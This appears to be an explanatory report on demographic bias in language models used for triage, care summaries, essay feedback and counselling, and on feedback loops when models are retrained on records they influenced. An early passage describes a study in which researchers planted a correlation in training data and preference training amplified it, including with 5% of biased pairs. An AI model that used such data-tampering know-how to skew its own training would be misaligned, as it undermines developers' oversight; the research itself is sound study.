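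Suppose 20% of a model's comments on Hispanic students' essays mention family duties, and these comments are better written than the rest. If a developer generates four comments for each essay and keeps the best-written one, 59% of the comments kept will mention family duties (1 − 0.8⁴), even though nobody intended the increase.

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI". Preference training then raised the share of answers with that word from 19% to nearly 100%. In another test, they mixed biased pairs into ordinary preference data, and amplification appeared when these pairs made up only 5% of the data.

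That result concerns the harmless word "AI", not a difference between social groups. The word's use did not increase when answers with and without it were equally good. The researchers also amplified sexist claims, but again in a model they had trained to pair such claims with good answers. Hahm and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the problem arises in ordinary training.

Preference training may also push the other way. Developers train models to respond carefully when race or sex comes up, so an explicit label may trigger a guarded answer that a name would not, as Young and Matthews (2026) point out in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*

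### Changing one descriptor

A counterfactual test compares a model's outputs for two versions of a case that differ in one descriptor. In simplified form, the model is counterfactually fair if

P(output = y | x, group a) = P(output = y | x, group b)

for every possible output y, where x is everything else in the case. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), for example, a model first triages a patient with no background given. The researchers then add one phrase about something like race, insurance or housing, and record any change in the answer.

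Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a changed answer does not always come from the descriptor. Young and Matthews cite an audit in which six models changed their decisions in 2.5% to 23.7% of identical repeats. Researchers have to measure this background rate before attributing a change to the descriptor. Stating a patient's race and implying it with a name can also lead to different conclusions. If a study uses only one name per group, it is unclear whether the model is responding to the group or to that name.

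If the descriptor has no bearing on the right decision, two different answers cannot both be correct, so a consistent difference means that the model's errors differ between the two groups. It does not show which answer is wrong. The test alone also cannot show whether the model reproduces or amplifies human bias, because it contains no record of how people treated the two groups.

### Emergency cases

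The largest test of this kind appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models, both proprietary and open-source, more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups. They also recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients.

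In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, regardless of why the patient had come to hospital, compared with 41–73% of cases for similar groups with GPT-4o.

*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI*, posted in May 2026, applied the same kind of test to OpenEvidence. Tens of thousands of American doctors use this tool daily, and it bases its answers on medical literature. The tool's advice on triage, tests and treatment was consistent across 20 patient labels, but it recommended mental health screening in 78–87% of responses about homeless patients, compared with 9% when the case gave no label. Some of this difference could be justified if homeless patients have more untreated mental illness,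 but a gap this large needs evidence that the extra screening helps.

Results for pain treatment were more reassuring. In November 2026, Young and Matthews reported tests of 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. They varied patients' race and sex, using explicit labels in some cases and only names in others. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their main set of models showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. Groups' average pain ratings were within one point of each other on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids was weaker, and a smaller first study of four models could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

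These findings are compatible because Omar's much larger test could detect smaller differences and the studies asked about different decisions. Symptoms and vital signs are strong evidence of how urgent a case is, but an emergency note may contain little about a patient's mental health, so the label could have more effect on answers about mental health.

### Teams of models

Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a case, hoping that the group will correct individual errors. In *Disparity Laundering* (October 2026), Wang, Wang and Yang tested whether this removes racial differences. They took 120 real emergency cases and made versions of each that differed only in the patient's stated race. Five copies of a model each gave the patient a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The copies then debated for two rounds and settled on a joint decision.

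The researchers tested five open-weight models (Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 and Llama) in four arrangements that varied which copies could read each other's answers. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 60 runs. In 57 runs, the teams triaged the Black version as more urgent on average, and in the other three there was no difference.

The gap averaged between 0.02 and 0.07 of a triage level, depending on the combination. A gap of 0.05 is equivalent to moving five in every 100 patients up one level. Before any discussion, changing the patient's race changed the triage level in about 8% of comparisons, and the Black version was rated more urgent about four times as often as the white version. Random variation could explain some of the changes, but not such a lopsided ratio. However, all 60 runs used the same cases, so they are not independent confirmations.

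Wang, Wang and Yang say that every model had at least one arrangement that amplified the gap. But averaged over all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, the gap was 0.044 both before and after discussion, so on average discussion reproduced the individual copies' bias. The increases in particular combinations may be chance, because Mistral's gap ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four arrangements even in the copies' first answers, which come before any discussion and so can't be affected by the arrangement.

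Adding an instruction to be fair at the final step, or removing every mention of race from that step's input, did little, changing the gap by about 0.02 at most. By then, race had already affected the triage levels that the copies had proposed. A reviewer would have struggled to notice this, because in a test with two of the models, none of the 1,983 written explanations for differing decisions mentioned race.

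Removing race from the original case closes the gap completely and barely changes accuracy, but other details in real records can still reveal a patient's race. The researchers propose giving each copy of the model a version of the case with a different race or none, so that the discussion combines them. When every copy could read all the others, this cut the difference between copies that saw a Black patient and those that saw a white one by 67–94%.

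### Is more urgent care an error?

Suppose a group of 100 Black patients and a group of 100 white patients are equally ill, and a model moves five of the Black patients from level 3 to the more urgent level 2. If level 3 was right for everyone, those five go ahead of white patients who need care just as much. But if five patients in each group should have been at level 2, the model was right about the Black patients and missed five white ones. The gap between the groups is the same in both cases, but correcting the first means moving the five Black patients back to level 3, while correcting the second means moving five white patients to level 2.

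Wang, Wang and Yang could check part of this, because hospital staff had recorded a triage level for 60 of the cases. The models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the staff had, and four of the five models were slightly more accurate for the Black versions of the cases. This suggests that some of the errors came from rating white patients as not urgent enough. But every model also rated more Black than white versions as more urgent than the staff had. The staff's levels may also be biased, since they are past decisions too. The models were off by an average of between 0.7 and one full level, roughly 20 times the racial gap, so a hospital would have good reason to worry about their accuracy for all patients.

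The researchers argue that a systematic difference is harmful in either direction. Emergency departments have limited staff, so treating one group as more urgent makes others wait longer, and unnecessary tests and admissions carry their own risks. If a hospital wanted to use extra urgency to make up for the undertreatment of Black patients elsewhere, it should choose that policy openly, and it would need evidence that the extra urgency reaches the patients who were undertreated.

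The direction of the difference also gives a clue to its cause. Young and Matthews cite many studies in which minority patients received less pain treatment than white patients. A model that copied such decisions would recommend less care for Black patients. The tests found the opposite, which may come from preference training, from text that discusses health inequality, or from real differences in risk. The tests cannot tell these explanations apart.

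A developer who assumes the bias runs in the usual direction could widen the gap. When Wang, Wang and Yang asked every copy to recognise and correct its own bias, the gap grew in 17 of the 20 combinations, possibly because the models corrected for undertreatment that was not there.

If changing a descriptor such as race changes a model's answer, the difference is not always an error. The colorectal cancer model that used race would count as unfair under a counterfactual test, although using race made its predictions better calibrated. Testers should decide in advance which descriptors could legitimately change the decision, and choose cases where the descriptor being tested should not matter.

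### Summaries of care records

Language models also summarise records for staff who make the decisions themselves. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) studied this using notes about 617 older people receiving care from a London council. Rickman made a male and a female version of each note, leaving out notes that would not make sense with the gender swapped, such as those recording a history of mastectomy. Llama 3 and Gemma, both released in 2024, and the older models BART and T5 then summarised each version at six lengths.

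Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women. Word counts show that Gemma's summaries emphasized men's health problems more than women's.

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |

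The overall difference in the use of health-related terms was small, about 5% for physical health and 8% for mental health, but some individual summaries differed a lot. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications". The word "despite" often introduced a statement that a woman was coping well.

Rickman found only 18 invented diagnoses across all the summaries, so Gemma was generally omitting women's problems rather than inventing men's. The council allocates care by need, so a woman whose summary sounds milder could wait longer or receive less care. The study did not test whether social workers decided differently after reading the summaries, and an in-person assessment might correct the impression a summary gave.

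### Feedback on students' writing

Teachers can tell a language model about a student and ask for personalised comments. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.3 70B and Llama-3.1 8B) the same 600 eighth-grade essays and asked for comments, changing one sentence about the writer. The table shows some of the words that became more or less common in the comments.

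| Stated identity | Compared with | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | powerful, experience, systemic | evidence, claim, grammar |
| Hispanic | White | family, cultural, English | evidence, claim, reasoning |
| Asian | White | respect, culture, academic | evidence, claim, counterargument |
| Female | Male | love, empathy, feel | specific, explain, data |
| English learner | No label | spelling, verb, tense | evidence, argument, reasoning |
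| Unmotivated | Motivated | let's, great, love | structure, clarity, nuanced |

In one study, models gave more praise and less criticism to students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian or female. Earlier research found that teachers, especially white teachers, do the same with minority students, sometimes because they fear seeming racist. The models may have learned this pattern from text written by people, but the study did not measure teachers' comments on the same essays, so it cannot show whether the models reproduced the pattern or amplified it.

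Tan and colleagues measured the size of the change by counting how often each group's 20 most distinctive words appeared. Calling a student Black raised the share of such words from 1.0% to 2.9%, and calling a student an English learner raised it from 4.9% to 8.7%. Some increase was guaranteed because the researchers had picked words that were more common in that group's feedback, so which words changed is better evidence of stereotyping than the size of the increase. Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects than stated identities.

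### When adapting is help

Personalised feedback is meant to vary somewhat with the student, and an English learner may well need more comments on verb tenses. But the student's essay is usually better evidence of that need than the label "English learner". Suppose one English learner writes a strong argument full of tense errors, and another writes fluent sentences with no argument. A good teacher would give them different advice, while a model that relied on the label would correct both students' grammar.

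A label can help when it adds something the essay cannot show, such as that a student has a learning disability and might need instructions in short steps. Even then, the feedback should simplify only the wording, not the ideas. In the study, English learners tended to get comments on language in place of comments on evidence and reasoning, so they got less help with the main purpose of a persuasive essay. A student's race is even less useful for judging what an essay needs. One comment encouraged a student labelled Black to write about young Black leaders, whether or not the student wanted to.

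The study did not measure whether such feedback improved or worsened students' revisions. More encouragement might help an unmotivated student. A school could test this by randomly giving students feedback written with or without the label and comparing their next drafts.

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, April 2026) found that sociodemographic labels affect a model's answers less when the model has better information. The study covered 243,000 answers from six models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek v3.2 and a Gemini Flash model. The models played school counsellors and rated a student's prospects and needs on a scale of 1 to 4.

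When the case included little besides a label, the models rated low-income students' paths after graduation 0.59 points lower than those of "a student", and affluent students' paths 0.39 points higher. Across decisions, the average effect of a label about family income or class fell from 0.31 points to 0.08 when the case included average grades and attendance. For racial labels, the effect fell from 0.15 to 0.06. A counsellor who asks a model for advice should therefore include the student's record and leave out family income unless it matters, as it does for questions about financial aid.

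Some of the differences did not follow familiar prejudices. When given minimal information, the models rated African American girls' college prospects 0.37 points higher than those of an unlabelled student, although research has found that teachers tend to underestimate Black students. When a case described a student in vague, negative terms, nearly every label raised the ratings. A developer who corrected only for lower ratings of minority students would miss these effects.

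### From test cases to real use

Most of these tests used short prompts and fixed answers. Adamczyk and colleagues allowed only single-letter answers, while a real counsellor would get several paragraphs, which can also contain differences. The researchers who tested OpenEvidence traced the disparity to the structure and tone of its explanations, which a multiple-choice test would not record.

Real records also contain more detail, which could reduce a model's reliance on group labels but also reveal the group in other ways. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a test that gave ten open-weight models sentences with the same meaning in four varieties of English. The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes, although the sentences did not state anyone's identity. The test concerned housing, but a student's essay or a patient's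 message could also reveal the writer's dialect.

A result for one model may not apply to another, or even to the same model with different settings. Young and Matthews found that the share of responses giving the same white male patient a high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models and settings. The hospital's choice of software could therefore matter far more to that patient than the group differences the study looked for.

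None of the tests named here covers a model released in late 2026, and GPT-5's results are a reason not to assume that newer models are fairer. A hospital or school can test the exact system it plans to use by running its own past cases several times unchanged and once with the patient's or student's group changed. That would measure the system's advice but not what doctors or teachers do with it, and they may correct the system's bias or adopt it.

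## Retraining on records the model has influenced

When doctors or teachers adopt a model's advice, their decisions go into the records that developers use to train the next model. Hospitals and schools have good reason to retrain because patients, treatments and courses change, and an old model becomes less accurate. But the new model then learns partly from the old model's output, and this feedback loop can train later models to repeat an earlier model's mistake as if it were correct.

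### How predictions get into the records

A prediction can change later training data by three routes:

- *Copying:* staff record the model's judgement as their own. A radiologist who sees "no finding" on the screen may write a normal report, and that report becomes a label for the next model.
- *Selective recording:* the records contain outcomes only for people whom the model selected, as at St George's.
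- *Changed outcomes:* the prediction leads someone to act, and the action changes what happens. A patient who gets early treatment because of a warning may never become seriously ill.

When treatment prevents an outcome that a model predicted, a good model can look wrong. Suppose 100 patients with similar test results each have a 40% risk of deteriorating, and a ward treats everyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. Treatment halves the risk, so 20 deteriorate. A new model trained on these records predicts a 20% risk for such patients, and the ward stops treating them. Of the next 100, 40 deteriorate. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) analyses this problem, in which a replacement model is miscalibrated because staff were already acting on the old one.

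This can also create a gap between equally ill groups. If the treatment works in group A but never reaches group B, the recorded risk is 20% in A and 40% in B. The next model flags only B, so group A loses a treatment that was working.

A model's wrong prediction can influence care in a way that makes it come true. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an intensive-care model that wrongly predicts a patient will die. Clinicians switch to palliative care, which aims for comfort instead of recovery. The patient then dies, and the records show the prediction as correct.

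### How far copying can widen a gap

A simple example with invented numbers shows how copying adds up. Teachers recommend group A for an advanced class more often than group B, with a gap of 10 percentage points. Each model widens the gap in its training labels by 10%. A share a of the new labels copy the model, and the rest come from teachers who judge independently and keep their 10-point gap. If each model trains only on the newest labels, then

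next gap = (1 − a) × 10 + a × 1.1 × last gap

| Labels that copy the model | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.5 points | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 80% | 10.8 | 13.1 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| 95% | 11.0 | 15.2 | 39.8 | Keeps growing |

The gap levels off if fewer than about 91% of labels copy the model. Above that share, each round of copying widens the gap by more than the independent teachers can correct, until it reaches its maximum.

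The loop widens the gap only because each training run amplifies it a little, for example through a cut-off. If the model only reproduced the gap in its data, the gap would stay at 10 points however many labels were copied from the model. Copying also slows improvement. If every teacher became unbiased overnight but 80% of labels were still copied from the model, more than half of the original gap would remain after five rounds.

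Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, prove a more general limit. Suppose each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model, and no training run adds more than δ to the bias in its data. The total added bias then never exceeds

(m + k)/m × δ

If δ is one percentage point, the limit is 2 points when the model supplies half of the new labels and 5 points when it supplies 80%. The theorem rules out endless growth as long as people supply some of the labels, because it assumes that a training run can never add more than a fixed amount. The example allows endless growth because each run adds 10% of a gap that keeps getting larger. A developer who wants to rely on the theorem would have to check that its assumption holds.

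Taori and Hashimoto tested the limit on images. In one experiment, half of the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds of retraining, the share the model labelled as dogs grew by only 0.3 percentage points when the model supplied half of the new labels, and by 0.8 points when it supplied 80%. Accuracy rose over the same period because the training set was growing, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen steady improvement.

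The loop was less stable in a harder task using the same collection of photographs as the cooking example. The researchers chose activities in which about 70% of the people were women. The first model labelled 90% of the people as women, and after 16 rounds the figure was 95% or 97%, depending on how many labels came from the model. The first training run added 20 points and the loop added no more than 7, partly because the figure could rise only 10 points further. With a δ of 20 points, the theoretical limit was above 100%, so it gave no protection.

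Feedback loops were more stable when a model gave each answer in the same proportion as it appeared in the training labels. For the advanced class, that would mean recommending some students by lottery, which few schools would accept.

### Updating a model in intensive care

Adam and colleagues simulated the loop with about 31,000 intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They trained models on the first three years of data to predict death within 48 hours, then updated them every year. They assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a recorded death.

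The models got worse at predicting real deaths, though such a model can seem to improve when its developer tests it against the corrupted records. The damage depended on several choices that a developer controls:

- *The cut-off.* Choosing the cut-off with the best initial F1 score gave a false positive rate of 19%. A stricter cut-off, with a rate of 9%, gave better predictions on average after the first few years.
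- *The size of the model.* With a false positive rate of 20%, a large neural network deteriorated much faster than logistic regression because it could fit the false labels more closely. On clean records, the network would eventually have done better. Penalising large weights slowed the damage substantially.
- *The age of the data.* In a separate test on income records, frequent updates did no extra harm if the developer kept the original data, but they did if newer records replaced it.

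Adam and colleagues use "error amplification" to mean a loss of overall accuracy, and they did not measure gaps between groups. But their assumption implies that one model's unequal errors between groups become a difference in base rates in the next model's training data. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would die. A model with a false positive rate of 10% in group A and 20% in group B adds 90 false deaths to A's records and 180 to B's. The recorded death rates are then 19% and 28%, although the groups were equally ill. A new model that reproduces this 9-point gap would look accurate and well calibrated in both groups.

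Hospitals often test a model in a "silent trial", in which it makes predictions that clinicians don't see. A silent trial cannot reveal a feedback loop, because the predictions don't affect care.

### When only selected people have outcomes

*Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle* (Scarone, 2026) simulates ten rounds of lending in which a bank learns only whether approved applicants repaid. In one set of records, 22% of all applicants would default. When each new model trained only on approved applicants, the share of defaulters in its training data fell to 17.1%. When the bank filled in the missing outcomes with the model's own predictions, the share rose to 26.8%.

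Filling in the outcomes this way gave the highest measured accuracy of the seven strategies. A model trained on everyone's true outcomes scored lower than one trained only on approved applicants, because the complete data was harder to predict. A bank that chose its strategy by measured accuracy would therefore have picked one of the worst. The study concerns credit, but an admissions office also lacks outcomes for the applicants it rejects, as does a clinic for the patients it doesn't test because a model didn't flag them.

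Selective recording can also magnify a small real difference. Adam and colleagues cite a proof by Ensign and colleagues that if a city assigns patrols only in proportion to the crimes that patrols discover, it will eventually send every patrol to the area that began with a slightly higher crime rate.

Medical testing could follow the same pattern. Suppose 11% of group A and 10% of group B have a disease, and a clinic gives each group 500 tests in the first year. It finds 55 cases in A and 50 in B. If it divides each year's tests in proportion to the cases found the year before, group A gets 72% of them after ten years and about 92% after 25, even though both groups still need testing almost equally.

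### People who learn a model's bias

People can pick up a model's bias even when they are not copying its answer to the current case. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one, 50 people saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "sad" 53% of the time, and a neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

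A new group of participants then judged other sets, saw the network's answer to each one and could change their own. Before seeing any of the network's answers, they chose "sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last block of trials, the answers they gave before seeing the network's were "sad" 61.4% of the time. Participants who instead saw other people's answers showed no such drift.

Both the network's output and participants' belief that it came from a network increased their bias. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network but 11% of disagreements with a person. When the researchers told participants that the network was a person, their bias still grew, but by less.

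The experiment also shows why the network amplified the original bias. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", it copied the tilt exactly, but when the labels were random with the same tilt, it answered "sad" every time. A model can therefore amplify bias more when human decisions are inconsistent, as in the advanced class example when no other feature predicts the teachers' recommendations.

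The influence can also make people more accurate. In another task, participants estimated the share of dots moving to the right, and working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. But they underestimated how much a biased algorithm had affected them.

These are quick judgements by people with little at stake, and the researchers did not retrain the network on the participants' new answers. A doctor with years of training may be harder to influence. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) describes hiring experiments by Wilson and colleagues that are closer to real decisions. Participants closely followed the racial preferences of a moderately biased model and resisted only when the bias was extreme.

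Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that bias compounds from one generation of models to the next. The hiring experiments support the claim that people adopt a model's bias, but they don't show that a later model learned that bias from those people.

### Evidence from systems in use

The best evidence from a working hospital system covers part of the feedback loop. In October 2020, St Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced CHARTwatch, which predicts which patients on medical wards will deteriorate. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 consecutive alerts using surveys and patient records. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts, and whether they agreed was associated with what they did next. The results were closest to a scenario in which an alert had a 10% chance of preventing the outcome.

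The researchers then simulated retraining instead of deploying new versions. Each round changed the model's AUC by less than 2%, but the effects added up over time. This suggests that one careful update would do little harm at this hospital. The researchers did not measure gaps between groups, so the simulation does not show how retraining would affect them.

Wisconsin's yearly retraining of its dropout system may also have created a feedback loop, since earlier versions had probably scored many of the students in the newer training data. If a high-risk label helped some of them graduate, the next model would predict a lower risk for similar students. But the evidence on whether labels changed graduation rates is inconclusive, so their effect on the training data is unknown.

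Some evidence of a complete loop comes from outside health and education. Adam and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Malik, which found that the property website Zillow's price estimates amplified errors in house prices. When the model overestimated a price, the loop tended to push prices up.

Even without retraining, a biased tool can affect groups differently because of how people respond to it. Brookings' *the human factor* describes simulated communities in which segregation or distrust of AI tools could worsen the effect of biased tools on health disparities. These simulations, which it calls "computer-assisted thought experiments", can show that such effects are possible but not that they occur in practice.

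### Keeping some records independent

The most direct protection against copying is to collect some labels that the model has not influenced. Adam and colleagues suggest asking clinicians for their opinion before and immediately after they see the prediction, for a random sample of patients. The difference would show how much the model influences them. In the simulation, correcting some false labels afterwards worked better than using a stricter cut-off to produce fewer of them.

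With this method, a clinician who has used a model for a year may no longer give an independent opinion. In Glickman and Sharot's study, participants' first answers drifted too. Labels from staff who don't use the model, or from physical measurements, would be safer. The sample also has to include enough patients from each group. If a hospital collects independent opinions on 5% of 2,000 patients, a group that makes up a tenth of the patients will have only about ten people in the sample.

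The remedy for selective recording is to accept a few people at random from those the model rejects. Scarone found that approving 2–5% of rejected applicants was enough to show how badly the loop had distorted the data. A clinic could do this cheaply by testing some low-scoring patients. A medical school would have to give a few places to applicants the model rejected, and might have to wait years for the results.

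Changed outcomes are harder to deal with, because a hospital can't withhold treatment from high-risk patients to learn what would happen without it. One option is to leave out the affected records. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, the most effective method was to drop every patient the model had flagged. This removes many of the sickest patients from the new data, along with a larger share of any group the model flags more often.

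Colacci and colleagues tested a narrower rule, which drops flagged patients only if they did not deteriorate, and found that it may help. But if an alert saves only one in ten of the patients who would have deteriorated, most of the dropped patients would not have deteriorated even without the alert. Dropping them makes flagged patients look riskier than they are, and AUC might not reveal this because it measures only ranking.

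Hospitals and schools can also record which score staff saw, when they saw it and what they did next, so that a developer can tell which labels the model may have affected. Taori and Hashimoto report that researchers at Google took a similar precaution, adding a hidden mark to machine translations to reduce the risk of training later models on them. Automatic methods for finding false labels are a poor substitute for such records. The ones Adam and colleagues tried did not work well, and on one set of credit records they did no better than chance.

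Checking a model for fairness before it goes into use is not enough either. Zezulka and Genin (2023), in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, argue that standard methods, which rely on past data, are poorly suited to assessing the effects of using the model. A hospital could measure those effects by introducing a model on some wards before others and comparing outcomes for each group of patients. The wards still waiting for the model would also provide labels that it has not influenced.
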